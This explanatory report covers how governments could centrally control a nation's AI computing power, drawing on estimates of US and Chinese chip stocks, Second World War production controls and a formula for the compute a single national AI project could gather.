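# State control of a nation's AI computing power and its effect on the balance of compute

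## AI computing power: how it is measured, produced and divided

State control of AI computing power is a government's ability to decide who uses the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. Governments can exercise it lightly, through subsidies and purchase contracts, or heavily, through legal orders and ownership. In the most extreme form, a single project, the state directs most of the nation's computing power for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to one public or private organisation. The United States and China are the main cases, because the United States has most of the world's AI chips and China is its nearest rival. How much computing power either state could gather for one project, and how much it would leave for everyone else, depends first on how many chips exist, how fast factories add to them, who owns them and whose work runs on them.

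### What AI chips do

The arithmetic in a large AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, but an AI chip does this arithmetic far faster because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known AI chips. Google has the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. "Compute" means processing capacity, and AI compute is the capacity of chips suited to training and running large models.

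Developers spend it in three ways. Training sets the internal numbers of a model by running huge amounts of data through it. Research experiments are smaller runs in which staff try out ideas before they commit to a big one. Inference is the running of a finished model to serve users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and everything else, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of its research and development share went to experiments, and the final training runs took the smaller part. (Epoch AI is a research institute whose public databases supply most of what outsiders know about the world's AI chips.)

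### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is of little use. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

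H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of the H100)

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). "8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip handles; shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations a second, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

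H100 equivalents (H100e) compare chips by their rated processing speed. They leave out how much memory a chip has, how fast it can read that memory, how well thousands of chips communicate over a network, and how good the software is. The measure can therefore understate a chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet the H20 has unusually fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 for serving users. The measure may also overstate Huawei's chips, because nobody outside China has shown how close they come to their rated speed in practice.

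Growth rates also depend on the measure used. According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over one recent year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold. The second figure uses a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The H100e indicates fairly well who can train large models, but less reliably who can serve them. Even as a count of operations, it is an estimate, because chip companies seldom publish unit sales. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

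### From design to data centre

A finished AI data centre is the end of a long chain, and a few companies dominate most of its links.

The first stage of producing AI chips is design, which American companies dominate. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips supplied 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about 65% of the output of the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000 and Amazon with 221,000. Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five, supplied 132,000, or about 3%.

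The designers send their plans to a factory that prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts its market share at about 90%. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in quantity, and Dean estimates SK Hynix's share at about 60%. In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS.

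Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces quarter by quarter how the scarcest input to AI chips has changed. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the constraint. In the second half of 2025 the same four companies consumed almost the entire world supply of HBM, partly because US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. All three memory makers have in effect sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Wafers have been easier to get, because AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity and their designers could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Wafer supply is tightening, however, as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a newer process.

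The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the AI buildout in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. In the short run, a government therefore cannot have extra chips made for a favoured project. It can only move that project ahead of other customers in the queue, and much of the queue is for factories in Taiwan and South Korea, outside the territory of both Washington and Beijing.

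Server assembly is less concentrated. American brands such as Supermicro and Dell compete with Taiwanese makers to build the chips into racks with cooling and network equipment. The last requirement is a site with electricity. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, and connecting it to a power supply is slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical large American project needs 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 42 months in Germany. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost.

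### Stock and new output

The stock of AI compute is the chips already installed. New output is what production adds to that stock over a period. A single country's stock also grows through imports and smuggling. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. If the typical delay is one quarter, about 16 million were in operation; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The total also includes chips that have worn out, but this matters little because so much of the stock is new.

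The stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute added by each quarter's chip sales has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Google's chip shipments are not slowing. Its manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

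The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add a little over 30 million, more than all the AI chips sold in previous years combined. If that growth lasts, a state that secured priority access to a year of new output for one project could gain more computing power than a state that seized every chip already in place.

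### Owners and users

The organisation that uses an AI chip often does not own it. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI had the use of 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, but owned very little of it. It rents capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Tables of chip ownership, such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, list the rented chips under those companies rather than under OpenAI.

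The owner of a data centre can rent it to a competitor. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the centre's entire capacity, around 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A government that wanted to redirect those chips would have to decide whether to order SpaceXAI, Anthropic or both to do so.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that five American hyperscalers, companies with very large data centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta held roughly a tenth.

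An October 2026 estimate based on customs records and domestic production, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The 72% includes every chip on American soil, whoever owns it, so its closeness to the hyperscalers' 71%, which includes chips in their data centres abroad, is a coincidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a similar American share, about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, with less than 5% for the European Union.

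### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%. Much of the difference comes from which chips each figure includes.

The lowest estimate of China's share comes from Epoch AI's ownership data. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the compute sold, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. The estimate covers chips that Nvidia and AMD sold to China legally, plus Huawei's. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

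Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling brought China 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate uses two models. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted. The other multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each is likely to move. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered, and the range used is 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's separate estimate is about 452,000. Such estimates are fragile, and news of a single case, in which prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth some $2.5 billion, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

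Including smuggled chips, China's total is nearly 2 million H100e, about a tenth of the world's 20 million. The customs-based estimate is also about 10%, but it may already include some smuggled chips, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally permit. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this rented compute is about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a large Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor. Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total for China of 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), which is an eighth of the world's compute or slightly more. A colleague's independent estimate,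 based on how much compute Chinese models need instead of on chip deliveries, came to almost the same total. The match surprised both writers, who are confident only in the order of magnitude.

Official totals use another unit, the petaFLOPS, which is a thousand trillion operations a second. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100e if the operations use 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 million if they use 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast. The figure was quoted without the number length or a list of the chips it includes.

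Surveys of known data centres are a weaker guide. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% and China 15%, but these are shares of the systems researchers could find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The chips inside China matter most in determining how much computing power Beijing could direct to a project of its own, and the best available figure for them is a tenth of the world's compute. Beijing can tell a Chinese company how to use capacity it rents in Johor, but those chips stay under foreign law, and the landlord or a foreign government could end the lease. China's own factories will not change the proportions soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

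### How much the frontier developers use

The companies that build the most advanced models set off the boom in AI chips, and it would be natural to assume that they use most of them. They probably do not. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
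| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation worldwide. OpenAI alone has about 11% of the world total. Using slightly earlier figures, Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. This is uncertain because if chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the world total drops to 12 million and the five have about half. The count also leaves out the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which are perhaps another 5% of the world total.

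The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and business users of Google's Gemini models. Google and Meta also run large systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, these systems used about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Outside these two companies, the remaining compute probably serves smaller model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI for images, audio and biology.

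This remainder determines how much compute a state could redirect. If the leading developers already used nearly every chip, a government could build a larger project only by merging them or taking compute from one to give to another. At the end of 2025, the United States had several million H100e outside the five leading developers, used by cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller firms. A single project could draw on those chips too, but this would hurt the people who depend on them now.

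The share of the world's compute held outside OpenAI and Anthropic may shrink. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. Outside forecasts gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about three times what OpenAI had a year before. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so it is far from certain that either growth rate can last that long. But the longer the two companies grow faster than the rest, the less a state would gain by adding everyone else's chips to theirs.

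## Degrees of state control, from subsidy to ownership

Governments have taken control of scarce industrial goods many times, and their methods differ mainly in how much choice they leave the owner. Central control is the state's power to decide who uses AI compute, whether or not it owns the chips. A state can gain some of that power through steering, priority orders, allocation, requisition or ownership.

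### The five degrees

Steering is the lightest form of state control. The state pays subsidies, grants or refuses permits, or buys chips and computing time, but it cannot make a company sell. A priority order legally requires a supplier to fill one customer's order before others. Under allocation, the state decides how much of a scarce good, if any, each user receives. Under requisition, the state forces an owner to give up property or its use, usually with compensation. Under ownership, the state holds lasting title to the chips or to the factories that make them.

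| Degree | Who decides who uses the chips | What the owner keeps | Who pays | Effect on the stock | Effect on new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The owner, in response to the state's terms | Title, profit and choice of customers | The state pays the subsidy or purchase price | Only if owners agree to sell or rent | Quick for chips on sale, years if it takes new factories |
| Priority order | The state picks who comes first, the supplier serves the rest | Title and the contract price | The favoured customer | None on chips already sold, unless the law also covers computing services | From the next deliveries |
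| Allocation | The state, for every user | Title and payment, but no free choice of customers | Each user pays for its share | Quick where the owner sells computing time | From the next allocation period, such as a quarter |
| Requisition | The state, once it has taken the property | A claim to compensation | The state | Quick, once officials take possession | Only if the state takes chips as they leave the factory, or takes the factory |
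| Ownership | Whichever public body runs the chips | No private owner remains | The state, running costs included | Immediate, if the central government commands the operators | None, unless the state also buys or makes more chips |

These are the speeds each method allows in principle, but lawsuits or technical work could slow any of them. Priority orders and allocation look cheap in the public accounts because the favoured customer pays an ordinary price, but much of the burden falls on the customers who wait or go without.

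The United States used all five during the Second World War, and its agencies left detailed records of how each one worked.

### What purchases could not do

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct the war economy. The board left the buying to the Army, the Navy and other agencies, which bought on a large scale. In 1944 the country made $61.3 billion worth of munitions out of a total output of $199 billion, according to the board's *War Production in 1944* (1945).

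Government spending drew factories into war work but did not determine which orders would be filled first. *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history that the US Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, describes how each procurement officer placed contracts wherever he could find a producer. Each producer then ordered machines, steel and valves, and the suppliers soon had more orders than they could fill. The Board found that the services' plans for 1942 totaled about $60 billion, while industry could produce an estimated $40 billion at most. Industry exceeded that estimate by 10%, but about a quarter of the orders still could not be filled.

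Steering can raise maximum capacity over several years. The Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* credits the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 with roughly doubling American aluminium capacity after the Korean War began, from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 alone, so a government that relied on subsidies for new factories would be adding capacity to a market that had grown much larger in the meantime.

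### How priority ratings lost their force

An act of June 1940 let the US president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 extended this priority to any order he considered necessary for defence, and to its subcontracts. Suppliers had to accept these orders. Officials gave each purchase order a rating, and factories filled the highest-rated orders first. The ratings included AA-3, AA-2X and AA-1, with AAA the highest.

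A rating gives its holder a place in the queue but no quantity of anything. Its value therefore depends on how many others hold the same one:

longest wait at the top rating = top-rated orders ÷ output per month

Suppose a factory makes 100 motors a month and has orders for 300. If 20 of those motors are on top-rated orders, their buyers get them within a week. If 250 are, the last of those buyers waits two and a half months, only slightly less than the three months he might have waited without ratings.

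American ratings followed this pattern within about two years. The Board had delegated both purchasing and the right to issue ratings to the military services, and an officer who wanted his programme to succeed had every reason to ask for a high rating and an early delivery date. Inspectors found steel in some shipyards that builders could not use for another 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. In the summer and autumn of 1942, clashes between high-priority orders briefly stopped scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines.

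The AA-1 rating was meant for the most urgent programmes, but by early 1943 it covered 80% of the orders at General Electric, according to the official history (1947) of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that built the atomic bomb. A factory with more AA-1 orders than it could handle had to fill them in the order they arrived. *Full Tide of War* describes how the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year away from launching while the Army waited with an urgent order, because the Navy had ordered first. Officials kept raising ratings, but a higher rating helped a project little when competing projects' ratings rose at the same time.

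A priority rating for AI chips would work well while one project held it, but would weaken as soon as the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their cloud providers obtained the same rating.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board first tried dividing materials plant by plant. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each factory reported all its needs to Washington, and the Board authorised what the factory could buy. In October 1942 the Board made this compulsory for some 10,000 large war contractors. The reports uncovered big surplus inventories, but the Army and several large industrialists attacked the plan as unworkable. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a new vice chairman of the Board, brought the rival camps together with a few advisers from Britain, which already rationed steel, and worked out a compromise. The Board announced it on 2 November 1942 as the Controlled Materials Plan.

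The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because almost every weapon and machine contained at least one of them. It ran in quarterly rounds:

1. The claimant agencies, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships), stated how much of each metal their programmes would need.
2. A Requirements Committee at the Board estimated the coming supply and divided it among the claimants.
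3. Each claimant divided its allotment among its prime contractors, the makers of finished goods.
4. Prime contractors passed shares of the metal on to their subcontractors, and these to their own suppliers.
5. Orders reached the mills with allotments behind them, so together they could not exceed what the committee had handed out.

Priority ratings had no equivalent of that last step. *Full Tide of War* describes the change as the country's move from a queue to rationing. Agencies could still exaggerate their needs, and many did, but they could no longer claim metal that did not exist.

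The original design had twelve claimants, and by 1944 there were thirteen. The War Production Board reported that the four military claimants received about 55% of the carbon steel that year, 75% of the alloy steel and 78% of the aluminium. The office for civilian requirements got less than 1.5% of the carbon steel, though civilians also benefited from the shares of separate claimants for food, transport and housing. The Board said it could not fully satisfy any claimant while materials were short.

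Ratings still applied to parts such as valves, motors and pumps, which the plan did not ration. For many programmes, these parts soon became scarcer than metal. From February 1943 the Board therefore fixed delivery schedules for the most critical parts and "froze" them, so that nobody could use a better rating to jump ahead.

The official histories regard the plan as a great success, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise in output it explains. It took full effect only on 1 July 1943, three years after the first priority law. Munitions output passed $5 billion a month that summer, but it had already been growing rapidly for more than a year. The Board had also made the services cut their plans. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell in stages from $62 billion to $31 billion, about what industry delivered. *Full Tide of War* concedes that all the other controls would have been futile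 without such cuts. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that rationing ended a type of conflict that ratings had made worse.

For AI chips, the nearest counterparts to steel and copper are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Most of the factories that produce these are outside the United States and China, so neither government could ration them at the source the way the Board rationed American metal.

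Control over one commodity also leaves a project exposed to shortages of others. In 1942 the Board gave its Rubber Director, the railway president William Jeffers, the power to allot all rubber. It refused him the same power over the materials for building synthetic rubber plants, so he had to compete for them with the aircraft and escort vessel programs. An official with full authority over AI chips would face much the same competition for transformers, cooling equipment and electricity.

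### What top priority got the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb programme is the obvious precedent for a single project with first call on national resources. Roosevelt personally ordered that it come before every other war programme. Yet its formal priority rating was AA-3 in July 1942, rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. AA-3 was the usual grade for war construction in 1942, and using it helped to hide how important the work was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also barred construction projects from the higher AA grades, which they reserved for programmes such as landing craft and aircraft fuel.

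The project's advantage came from the authority, obtained in September 1942, to assign the AAA rating to any individual item that it could not otherwise get in time. According to the Manhattan District, no other body had this power. The project had an urgent $5 million order at General Electric, where 80% of orders were rated AA-1. Its own AA-3 rating would have left the order far down the queue, but AAA moved it to the front. From October 1944 to February 1945, the project accounted for $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings issued nationwide.

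The Board could also issue a directive, a written instruction to one manufacturer to make or deliver an order ahead of others. The project received thousands of directives, more than any other user, including about 1,200 of the highest grade for steel. It always received the steel, copper and aluminium allotments it requested under the Controlled Materials Plan, although its forecasts were often wrong and it returned surpluses at the end of each quarter.

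Even this did not get the project everything it needed. The magnets of one uranium plant needed more copper than the project could take without seriously disrupting artillery shell production, so the Treasury lent it about 14,700 tons of silver instead. Machine tool makers quoted four to six months for 70 tools that the Los Alamos laboratory wanted almost at once. A directive would have taken them from other urgent programmes, so the project's staff found usable ones at an aircraft factory that was losing its contracts, and stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking them. About 4,000 of the project's roughly 9,000 machine tools were second-hand.

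During a gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, officials ranked factories by their importance to the war to decide whose supply to cut. They ranked several of the project's essential suppliers too low because secrecy kept them from knowing what those suppliers were making.

By the spring of 1944, the project's contractors had placed more than 100 AAA orders with Thordarson Electric, a Chicago maker of transformers, and each contractor told the company that its own job was the most important in the war. Once again, too many orders had the top rating for it to settle which came first, this time within a single project. Project staff adopted the Board's nationwide remedy and scheduled nearly all of the plant's production themselves for about a year. A national AI project with several research teams sharing one pool of chips would face the same problem, and no outside rating could solve it.

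The Manhattan District wrote its history partly to show that it had interfered little with other war work, so its reassurances on that point deserve some caution. It is easier to believe the District when it admits to "countless last minute procurements" by contractors and scientists who knew they would get whatever they wanted, and to constant complaints from the Board and the Army's supply command.

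The closest parallel for computing is an order about electricity. The reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium, could not tolerate even a short power cut. In September 1944 the Board directed the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal electricity supplier in the region, to serve Hanford before all other customers in an emergency, whatever its contracts said. No such emergency occurred, so the order was never tested. It covered a service from existing equipment, so nothing had to be built or change owners. A priority order for time in existing data centres would work the same way.

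### Requisition and ownership

In 1940 and 1941, Congress gave the president the power to requisition defence materials and equipment. Officials could use it only if the need was immediate and they had run out of other ways to get the property on fair terms. They rarely used it. The War Production Board reported that in 1944 it made seven seizures and other agencies made 46, mostly to put idle equipment and scrap to work.

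The count understates the effect of the requisition power, because owners knew it could be used. The Board's negotiators obtained rubber thread, kapok and crawler tractors through voluntary sales from owners who might otherwise have had them seized. A data centre company facing a credible threat of requisition might likewise agree to rent out its chips, and the deal would look like an ordinary contract. However, the wartime record is a weak guide to seizing equipment in full use, because officials seldom took such equipment. The DPA also originally contained a requisition power, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

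Owning a plant did not give the government full control over its production. The government owned the Hawley plant, where the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers made blowers for the uranium works in Tennessee. When production fell behind in 1944, the Board fixed the plant's schedule and put AAA ratings on its orders, but in August it still had to issue another directive to move about 300 machinists there from the company's main factory. Although the government owned the building and the machines, the workers were employees of a private company with other customers.

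Bonneville and the silver are similar cases. Although Bonneville was a federal supplier and the silver was federal property, the project still needed a directive from the Board for the electricity and the Treasury's consent for the silver, because different parts of the government controlled them.

### Policies that resemble central control

Export controls block chip sales to foreign buyers but leave a company free to choose among its customers at home. In 2025 they left more high-bandwidth memory for American chip designers, but no official decided how much Nvidia or Google received. A state could enforce strict export controls without knowing who uses the chips on its own territory.

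A public research cloud is a set of chips that the state buys or rents for universities and small firms, which usually apply for access. The cloud gives the state central control over those chips only. A cloud of 20,000 H100e would be 0.1% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Such a cloud gives the state central control of the nation's compute only if it contains a large share of that compute, or if officials can order private chips to be added to it.

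The managers of the five American hyperscalers decide who uses most of the world's AI compute. Market concentration like this puts decisions in few hands, as state power does, but it doesn't by itself give a government any say in them. It would, however, make state control much easier to impose. Wartime officials had to steer tens of thousands of contractors, whereas an American government could reach most of the nation's AI compute through five companies.

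Some governments are also building networks that send computing jobs to whichever data centre has room, and China has the most ambitious plans. Such a network can get more useful work out of a country's chips. But if the owners decide how much capacity is spare, the operator can distribute only what they release. The network becomes a tool for allocating computing power once the operator can remove an owner's job to make room for someone else's.

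### Hard cases

A state that buys most of a year's AI chips at market price is using steering, since it compels nobody to sell. It owns the chips it buys and can decide who uses them for as long as it keeps them. This gives it central control over part of the stock, but no control over the chips it did not buy or over new production. The next year, another buyer could outbid it, or the sellers could refuse to sell to it.

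A private firm that receives every new chip by state order owns the chips, earns the profit and may have no public shareholders. Yet this is the strictest form of allocation, because no other user gets any. How much control the state keeps depends on the powers it retains. Central control continues if the state can give next quarter's chips to a competitor or tell the firm which work to run. If it granted the chips permanently and kept no such powers, it used central control once and then handed that control to the firm.

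The hardest case is a state that owns many data centres but lets provinces run them. The data centres are fully publicly owned, but each province may fill its machines with work from local companies and its own projects, and compete with its neighbours for more machines. The national government's control depends on whether it can order a province to clear its machines for a national project and make it comply. If it can, the provinces are only operators, but if it has to bargain with them, it is in the same position as the Manhattan Project when it had to ask the Treasury for silver.

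A state has central control when it can put one user's work ahead of another's, make the people who run the machines comply, and change its decisions later. It can do this without ownership. The War Production Board owned almost none of the steel it rationed, and Thordarson remained a private company in the year the Manhattan Project scheduled its production. Ownership also does not guarantee control, as the delays at the government's own Hawley plant showed.

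## How much compute a single project could gain

A state with central control can give a single project chips already installed in the country and chips that arrive later. The size of the project depends on how much of each it gets and how fast the national stock grows.

### The share formula

Suppose a project takes a share a of the installed chips on its first day and a share b of all the chips that arrive afterwards. Count the stock on the first day as 1 and let it grow by a factor G, so that G = 3 means it has tripled. The additions are then G − 1, and the project has a + b(G − 1) out of a total of G. Dividing and rearranging gives:

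project's share of national compute = b − (b − a) ÷ G

Suppose a project starts with half the chips and gets 80% of the new ones. Its share is 50% on the first day (G = 1), 65% once the stock has doubled (G = 2), and 77% once the stock has grown tenfold (G = 10). The share keeps rising toward 80% as the old chips become a smaller fraction of the total (1 ÷ G), but it never reaches 80% because those chips still count.

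Once the stock has more than doubled, b (the share of new chips the project gets) matters more than a (the share of installed chips it gets). The world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace it doubles in less than eight months. If a government seized every installed chip but got none of the new ones, its project would hold a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two. Taking only the new chips, but all of them, would give it two thirds and then eight ninths. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead, seizing the installed chips would give the larger project for almost four years.

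The formula ignores retired chips, but this makes little difference while the stock is growing fast. Dean assumes that a chip is usable for about four years. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, only about 5% of it reaches that age in any one year. It matters more that G is the growth of the country's own stock, which may be far slower than the world's if the country loses access to imports. Its project then depends much more on the chips the country already has.

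### The Chinese project in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop, published by a small group of forecasters in April 2025. In it, China realizes in 2026 that it is falling behind, largely for lack of compute, and gathers its chips for one national project. China holds 12% of the world's AI compute at that point. Almost 50% of China's compute serves the project, and over 80% of its new chips go to one site, the Centralized Development Zone.

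That makes a about 0.5 and b about 0.8. The growth rate comes from Dean, who wrote the scenario's compute forecast. He expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. He also expected China's share of the world total to stay roughly constant, so the Chinese stock grows at the same rate as the world's. The project's share of Chinese compute is then:

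- after one year, 0.8 − 0.3 ÷ 2.25 = 67%
- after two years, 0.8 − 0.3 ÷ 5.06 = 74%

Multiplying the project's share of China's compute by China's 12% share of the world's compute gives the project's share of the world total. The table also shows what happens if the project gets all the new chips.

| Years since the start | Part of the stock older than the project | Share of China's compute, 80% of new chips | Share of the world's | Share of China's compute, all new chips | Share of the world's |
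|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 6.0% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 67% | 8.0% | 78% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 74% | 8.9% | 90% | 10.8% |

The scenario's summary gives the project 10% of the world's compute, slightly more than the 8% or 9% from the main calculation. In the summary, all new chips also go to the Centralized Development Zone, and on that assumption the project passes 10% during the second year. The two versions are roughly consistent as long as the 10% includes the older chips that serve the project from elsewhere. Counting only new chips, the site itself would hold 6.7% of the world's compute after one year and 9.6% after two.

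In a separate post, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, describes China as having 15% of the world's compute and gathering 10 percentage points of that for a single project. That is two thirds of the country's compute, which matches the formula's result for one year, so the post differs from the main calculation only in its figure for China's total compute. Dean's figure is higher, with 90% of Chinese compute, or about 12% of the world's, working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) by the end of 2027. A project that began with half the country's chips would need every new chip for two years to reach 90%.

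The assumed growth rate for the world's compute has so far proved too low, but this hardly affects the result. If the Chinese stock tripled every year, the project would have 70% of it after one year instead of 67%. A slower Chinese buildout would matter more. Suppose the world's stock grew 2.25-fold in a year and China's only 1.5-fold. The project would have 60% of Chinese compute, but China's share of the world's compute would have fallen from 12% to 8%. The project would then have 4.8% of the world's compute, less than the 6% it started with. This case deserves some weight because Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies had been falling, at least before counting smuggled chips.

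### How much time the extra compute is worth

A project that controls a large share of national compute may still gain little if the leading developer already had most of that share. The consolidation factor, which measures the gain, is the single project's compute divided by that of the largest separate developer before consolidation.

The factor can also be expressed as time. If the largest developer multiplies its compute by g every year, it will eventually reach the project's size without any help from the state. After t years it will have grown by g multiplied by itself t times, and t is the time gained when that product equals the consolidation factor. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

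time gained in years = ln(consolidation factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Consolidation factor | Growth of 2.25 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 21 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 31 months | 23 months | 18 months |

Each doubling of the factor adds the same number of months to the time consolidation saves. That time is shorter when the leading developer is growing faster on its own.

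Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, independently calculate that merging America's AI compute under one organisation would multiply the compute of the largest project by 4 to 5. They conclude that this alone would move the growth of AI training forward by about a year. The formula agrees. With the trend they use, growth of four times a year, it gives 12 months for a factor of 4 and about 14 months for a factor of 5.

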